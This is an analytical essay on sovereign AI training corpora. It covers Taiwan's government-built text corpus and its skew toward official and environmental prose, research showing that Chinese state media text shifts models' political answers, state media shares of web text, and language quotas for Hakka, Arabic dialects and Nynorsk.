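Agarwal and colleagues tested models on writing tasks, because most people don't use a model to answer exam questions about their own country. They asked 115 Indians to write short texts about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that suggestions from a global model made Indians' writing more like Americans'.

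Sarvam-M hardly changed this. For foods and public figures, 92 percent of its first suggestions weren't Indian. These included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It usually suggested Diwali as a festival, where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M proposed celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs.

Agarwal and colleagues then used software to compare the texts with those that Indians had written without help. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o and 0.575 with Sarvam-M. This very small difference may not even reflect style, because the software also rates texts as more similar when they share a subject, such as Diwali.

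Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian had a much bigger effect on subject matter, and all of its first suggestions then named something Indian. But the descriptions still sounded like a tourist brochure, with "spices that tell a story" and festivals full of lights and laughter, and the texts were no closer to unaided Indian writing than before.

Airtime for French songs on French radio grew more than their audience did, partly because stations played them when fewer people were listening. Local text in a model's training data may also have less effect than its share suggests, because it matters most when someone asks about the country and much less when, for example, an Indian asks in English for help with an essay about food. A quota would give the model local text to learn from, but it wouldn't change which questions people ask.

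A model pretrained mostly on Indian writing might still suggest better sentences about Indian food. Sarvam-M can't show whether it would, because most of Sarvam-M's behavior comes from the French model it was built on.

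## Government corpora and the weight of official language

The effect of local text on a model depends partly on which local text developers can get. If a law suddenly required a lot of it, most of what they could use quickly and legally would be official text: laws, parliamentary records, agency websites and government reports, perhaps with some edited news. This text is already digital and proofread, and its country of origin is clear.

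Everyday language is much harder to collect. To use an hour of conversation from a market, someone has to record it, get the speakers' consent, transcribe it and decide how to spell words that have no agreed spelling. Forum posts are already written down, but thousands of people own the rights to them, and many contain personal information. A model trained on whatever is easiest to collect could end up writing in the style of government documents.

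### How Taiwan built its corpus

Most Chinese text online uses the simplified characters of mainland China, while Taiwan uses traditional ones. In October 2023 a Taiwanese research institute withdrew a language model meant for traditional Chinese, apparently because it gave controversial answers. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, investigated and found a shortage of suitable text. The team behind TAIDE, Taiwan's state-backed model, had been collecting text largely on its own and had only 58 public-sector datasets.

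The government had published more than 50,000 open datasets, but only about 1,000 of them were text, according to OCAC News. A model learns very little about writing sentences from, for example, a table of rainfall figures.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA, 數位發展部) opened the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus on 24 December 2025. MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!* gives its initial size as 600 million tokens in more than 2,000 datasets. More than 200 agencies contribute, including the councils for Hakka and Indigenous peoples. By December 2026 the corpus had grown to 6.5 billion tokens, according to 蕃新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). That is about 0.04 percent of the amount of text used to train *Apertus*, the Swiss model.

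The Environment Ministry supplied about 3.5 billion of those tokens, covering subjects such as water quality, climate and environmental protection. So most of the corpus that MODA created to teach models about Taiwan's language and culture is environmental research.

Prizes for the largest contributors, which MODA announced in July 2026, may have encouraged this. The rules, 數位發展部's *115 年度臺灣主權AI語料貢獻獎勵活動簡章* (2026), rank agencies only by their total number of tokens, so an agency that contributes 11 million tokens of water-quality reports ranks above one that contributes 10 million tokens of Hakka conversation. The Environment Ministry came first among central agencies.

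The timing fits too. The whole corpus held just over 2 billion tokens in August, according to 三立新聞網's *資服等業者申請使用主權AI訓練語料庫 數發部擴增民間內容* (2026), so well over a billion of the ministry's tokens must have arrived later. But the only reward was a certificate and some publicity, and the ministry might have released its reports anyway.

### Permission to use the text

Taiwan's copyright law makes official prose the easiest to release. It doesn't protect laws, official documents, or the speeches and press releases that officials write as part of their job. Before an agency can release a report it commissioned, it has to check whether the contract gave it the copyright and whether the report contains anyone else's work.

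MODA explained these rules to local governments in a briefing, 數位發展部's *建構「臺灣主權 AI 訓練語料庫」地方政府語料徵集研商會議* (2026). MODA wants human-written, reviewed text in connected prose rather than tables or lists. The ten types it suggests include gazettes, policy papers, yearbooks, local histories and festival leaflets. The type closest to conversation covers common questions to citizens' hotlines and replies from customer-service mailboxes.

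Requiring human-written text should keep out machine-written filler, which would otherwise be the cheapest way to win the award. Unfortunately, requiring review excludes most informal writing along with the bad writing, since hardly anyone has a text message reviewed before sending it.

Agencies can choose between two licences. One lets anyone use the text for any purpose. The other allows only AI training, and developers must name the source of each dataset, label their models' output as AI-generated and try to prevent output that closely resembles the original text. Under 數位發展部's *臺灣主權 AI 訓練語料庫申請須知及使用規範* (2025), developers apply for access by describing their project, model and computing resources, and normally get an answer within seven working days. Foreign developers may also apply, so this text, unlike the newspapers that Norway's national library has licensed, could reach the models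 most people use.

In October 2026, only 111 of the 7,161 datasets in Taiwan's sovereign AI corpus, or about 1.6 percent, came from outside government, according to 數位時代's *台灣主權AI語料庫僅1%來自民間！想讓AI懂台灣，為何這麼難？* (2026). One reason is fear of prosecution. A doctoral student took traditional Chinese text from an American open-source site and shared it for free. The text included 140,000 stories from Taiwan's Central News Agency, which filed a criminal complaint, and the student apologised as part of a settlement.

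Newtalk新聞's *讓AI讀書算犯法？* (2026) describes this case and how it worries Wu Che-yu, an artist who started a community-run collection called Taiwan.md. The collection had 1,123 articles in October. Its volunteers want models to know about local dishes such as jute-leaf soup and to stop using mainland words for everyday things. They discard anything with doubtful copyright, and much of what remains comes from academic papers, blogs and official material, so even a community project relies partly on the government's prose.

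### Hakka, Taiwanese and the Indigenous languages

MODA's announcements don't break the corpus down by language. The best clue to the share in languages other than Mandarin is the Hakka Affairs Council's contribution, which MODA put at about 20 million tokens when the corpus had 1.5 billion, or 1.3 percent. If nobody has added more Hakka material since, the share is now 0.3 percent, although about a fifth of Taiwan's people identify as Hakka.

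Even that figure overstates the amount of Hakka, because the contribution includes policy research about reviving the language, probably written in Mandarin, along with poetry, transcripts of speech, vocabulary lists and questions from language exams. The corpus also contains dictionary data for Taiwanese, the language of the island's largest group, and transcripts of Taiwanese-language television. MODA gives no token counts for the Taiwanese material or the Indigenous languages.

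The corpus website of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) has a sample application to show developers how to fill in the form. The imaginary applicant wants to train a Taiwanese-language model but requests two Mandarin dictionaries.

### What Chinese state media does to a model

Official text can carry a government's opinions as well as its style, and there is good evidence that models pick these up. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched Chinese training data for what they call state-coordinated media. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

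They then searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long stretches of wording shared with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

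Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other sites that had copied or quoted the official wording, so a developer who excluded every government website would still train on most of these documents.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by training copies of Llama 2, an open model that had been trained on little Chinese text, on three different sets of documents. The sets were scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably than the original almost 80 percent of the time. If the training had made no difference, this figure would have been about 50 percent.

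The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The comparison with unscripted news matters most because it suggests the government's wording had an effect beyond that of the subject matter. When Waight and colleagues asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes. After the model was trained on 64,000 scripted articles, its answer was that China was a democratic country.

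The effect was strongest in Chinese. Of the other languages and scripts tested, those that share characters with Chinese changed most, with traditional Chinese ahead of Japanese. Mainland state media can therefore affect the answers Taiwanese users get, which supports Taiwan's case for collecting its own text.

### Answers in Chinese and in English

Commercial developers don't let outsiders retrain their models with different data, so Waight and colleagues compared languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers and had nine research assistants judge each pair without knowing which language each answer came from. The assistants found the answer from the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer from the Chinese question about half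 the time, as expected by chance.

This could partly reflect the views of ordinary people who write in Chinese, but a wider comparison makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. Waight and colleagues tested 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly there, and found that where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In countries with a free press, there was little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

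The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated them on newer models and found that all of these were also more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

Training data doesn't fully explain political bias in models' answers, however. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and found that the Chinese model DeepSeek was more biased in English than in Chinese, by 40 percentage points. If the bias came only from the mix of training text, one would expect more bias in Chinese. The study speculates that the developer may have tuned the model's English answers for foreign readers. Chinese developers are also legally required to restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains, so their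 models' answers are poor evidence of what training data does on its own.

Official text can also be useful. Waight and colleagues' smaller study of vaccine schedules, which differ between countries, suggests that public health agencies influence models too. A parent who asks when a child needs a measles vaccine is better off if the model has learned the answer from the health ministry.

An institution is expected to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and is used mainly in one country. A government corpus in a small language could easily meet all these conditions, even if nobody meant it as propaganda.

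### How much of the web is state media

Public broadcasters and state news agencies already supply much of the online text in some languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured their share in a large open corpus of web pages. "Controlled" here means that a government has editorial control over the outlet:

| Language | Share of pages from state or public media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
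|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

(The controlled outlets in Uyghur aren't necessarily Chinese. Li and colleagues also put the American government's Radio Free Asia in this group.)

For Chinese the share is only 0.2 percent, below the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different corpora, and Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied wording wherever it appeared. Twelve percent of 1.64 percent is also about 0.2 percent, so the figures agree quite well. A regulator who classified text by its website, which is the cheapest method, would have missed nearly nine-tenths of the official wording.

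Rules that let publishers refuse AI training can increase the share of training data that comes from government-controlled outlets. In English, controlled outlets' share of all state and public media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when many independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers and controlled ones mostly didn't. A government that wants to spread its views has little reason to opt out. These pages were still only 0.19 percent of the English web in 2025, so the effect on English is probably small. It could be large in a language where such outlets supply a tenth of the text.

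### The standard language and the spoken one

A large Arabic corpus can still leave out how people talk. Newspapers, laws and news bulletins use standard Arabic, which children learn at school. At home people speak Egyptian, Moroccan, Iraqi or another variety, and speakers from distant countries can find each other hard to follow. A legal requirement for Arabic text would probably bring in a lot of standard Arabic and very little Moroccan.

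Language models generally understand Arabic dialects better than they write them, and often answer Egyptian Arabic questions in Modern Standard Arabic. The mix of training text must explain part of this, because a model can't learn words it never sees. But if a model writes good Egyptian Arabic after a user gives it a few examples, it must already have learned the dialect, so a lack of text can't be the whole problem. Fine-tuning may have trained it to answer formally. More dialect text in pretraining wouldn't change that habit, but a few thousand fine-tuning examples in Egyptian Arabic might.

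Radio had the same problem a century ago. Nearly all the BBC's early announcers spoke with the accent of educated southern England, which listeners everywhere could understand but most didn't share. Taiwan went further and made the standard language compulsory. Under martial law, the government used schools, administrative rules and control of the media to make Mandarin the language of public life, according to 監察院. The broadcasting law of 1976 set a kind of content quota, but it protected the language of the state from the languages most people spoke at home. It required stations to use mainly Mandarin and to reduce what it called dialects year by year, and the legislature didn't remove that clause until 1993.

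Norway has used a quota for the opposite purpose. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and just over a tenth of schoolchildren have Nynorsk as their main one. The public broadcaster, NRK, must use Nynorsk for at least 25 percent of its content.

That rule, which Norway made for listeners and viewers, has also produced a useful amount of training text and may now be helping language models. Public media supply 7.7 percent of Nynorsk web pages, a larger share than in Bokmål, which isn't among the 14 languages with the highest shares. Some of the difference would exist without the quota, because other publishers produce so little Nynorsk.

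The quota works well partly because it applies to one organisation, NRK, which has a steady budget and can hire journalists who write Nynorsk. But it adds much more variety in written standard than in register, because NRK's news stories in Nynorsk are still edited news.

### When culture is an excuse for censorship

Two Freedom House researchers warn in Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* that a government in a country without free speech can use the promotion of local culture to justify controlling what a model says. But they agree that it is sensible to build AI systems that reflect local culture.

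Their examples include Pathumma, a model that a Thai government agency trained to "understand Thai context and culture". They expect companies that give in to government pressure to build Thailand's heavy censorship of criticism of the monarchy into their AI systems. In 2025, Russia and Belarus announced a joint plan for AI based on "fundamental and traditional values", which both governments also cite to justify restricting access to the global internet. Russia has since written a values test into its law on sovereign models.

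Promoting culture and hiding criticism both involve adding approved local text, so it is hard to tell from a corpus which one a government is doing. The material it removes is better evidence. Taiwan's ministry lets agencies withhold material that the freedom of information law restricts, but it has no rule like China's against harming the national image.

More local text won't necessarily help users if the developer blocks answers. In an experiment that Just Security describes, DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about labour organising in China than ChatGPT or Gemini but suppressed it more aggressively, so Chinese workers still couldn't get it.

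### Would a quota for Hakka help?

A government that wanted more than official prose could reserve part of a corpus for minority languages, pay communities to build their own collections, or transcribe spoken archives. If Taiwan reserved 5 percent of its 6.5 billion tokens for Hakka, it would need 325 million Hakka tokens. The Hakka Affairs Council has supplied about 20 million, including the research reports.

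Television could provide some of the missing 305 million. If an hour of talk comes to about 20,000 tokens, the calculation is

*hours needed = missing tokens ÷ tokens per hour = 305 million ÷ 20,000 ≈ 15,000*

A Hakka channel that made three hours of new talk a day would need about 14 years to produce that much, or about two years to meet a 1 percent quota. An archive of old programmes could cover the smaller quota almost immediately, though transcription would cost money and rights holders might need to be paid.

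Agencies would be tempted to meet the larger quota by translating text they already have. Machine-translating less than a tenth of the Environment Ministry's text would fill the gap, but about 94 percent of the Hakka corpus would then be about subjects like water quality. MODA's condition that people must have written the text forbids this, but someone would have to check. A better rule would require a minimum number of hours of transcribed speech, because a quota based only on language would count a translated report the same way as a grandmother's story.

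There is some evidence that this could work on a modest scale. The public broadcaster's Taiwanese-language channel was one of three winners outside government in Taiwan's 2026 award, for giving transcripts of programmes about everyday life. The award was based on the number of tokens, so the channel must have contributed more than nearly every other donor outside government. As with Nynorsk in Norway, a broadcaster with a duty to use a less favoured language was a good source of training text.

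Waight and colleagues noticeably changed a model's answers with only 6,400 news articles, probably less text than a year of Hakka television would provide. But they trained the model on those articles separately, after its main training. A developer whose corpus has trillions of tokens would have to repeat the Hakka transcripts or save them for later training to get a similar effect.

Thailand could set the same quota for transcribed speech in one of its regional languages. A model trained on that speech would learn how people there tell jokes and argue about football, which it couldn't learn from a ministry's yearbook. It still wouldn't learn what they think of the king, because few people would risk saying it while being recorded.
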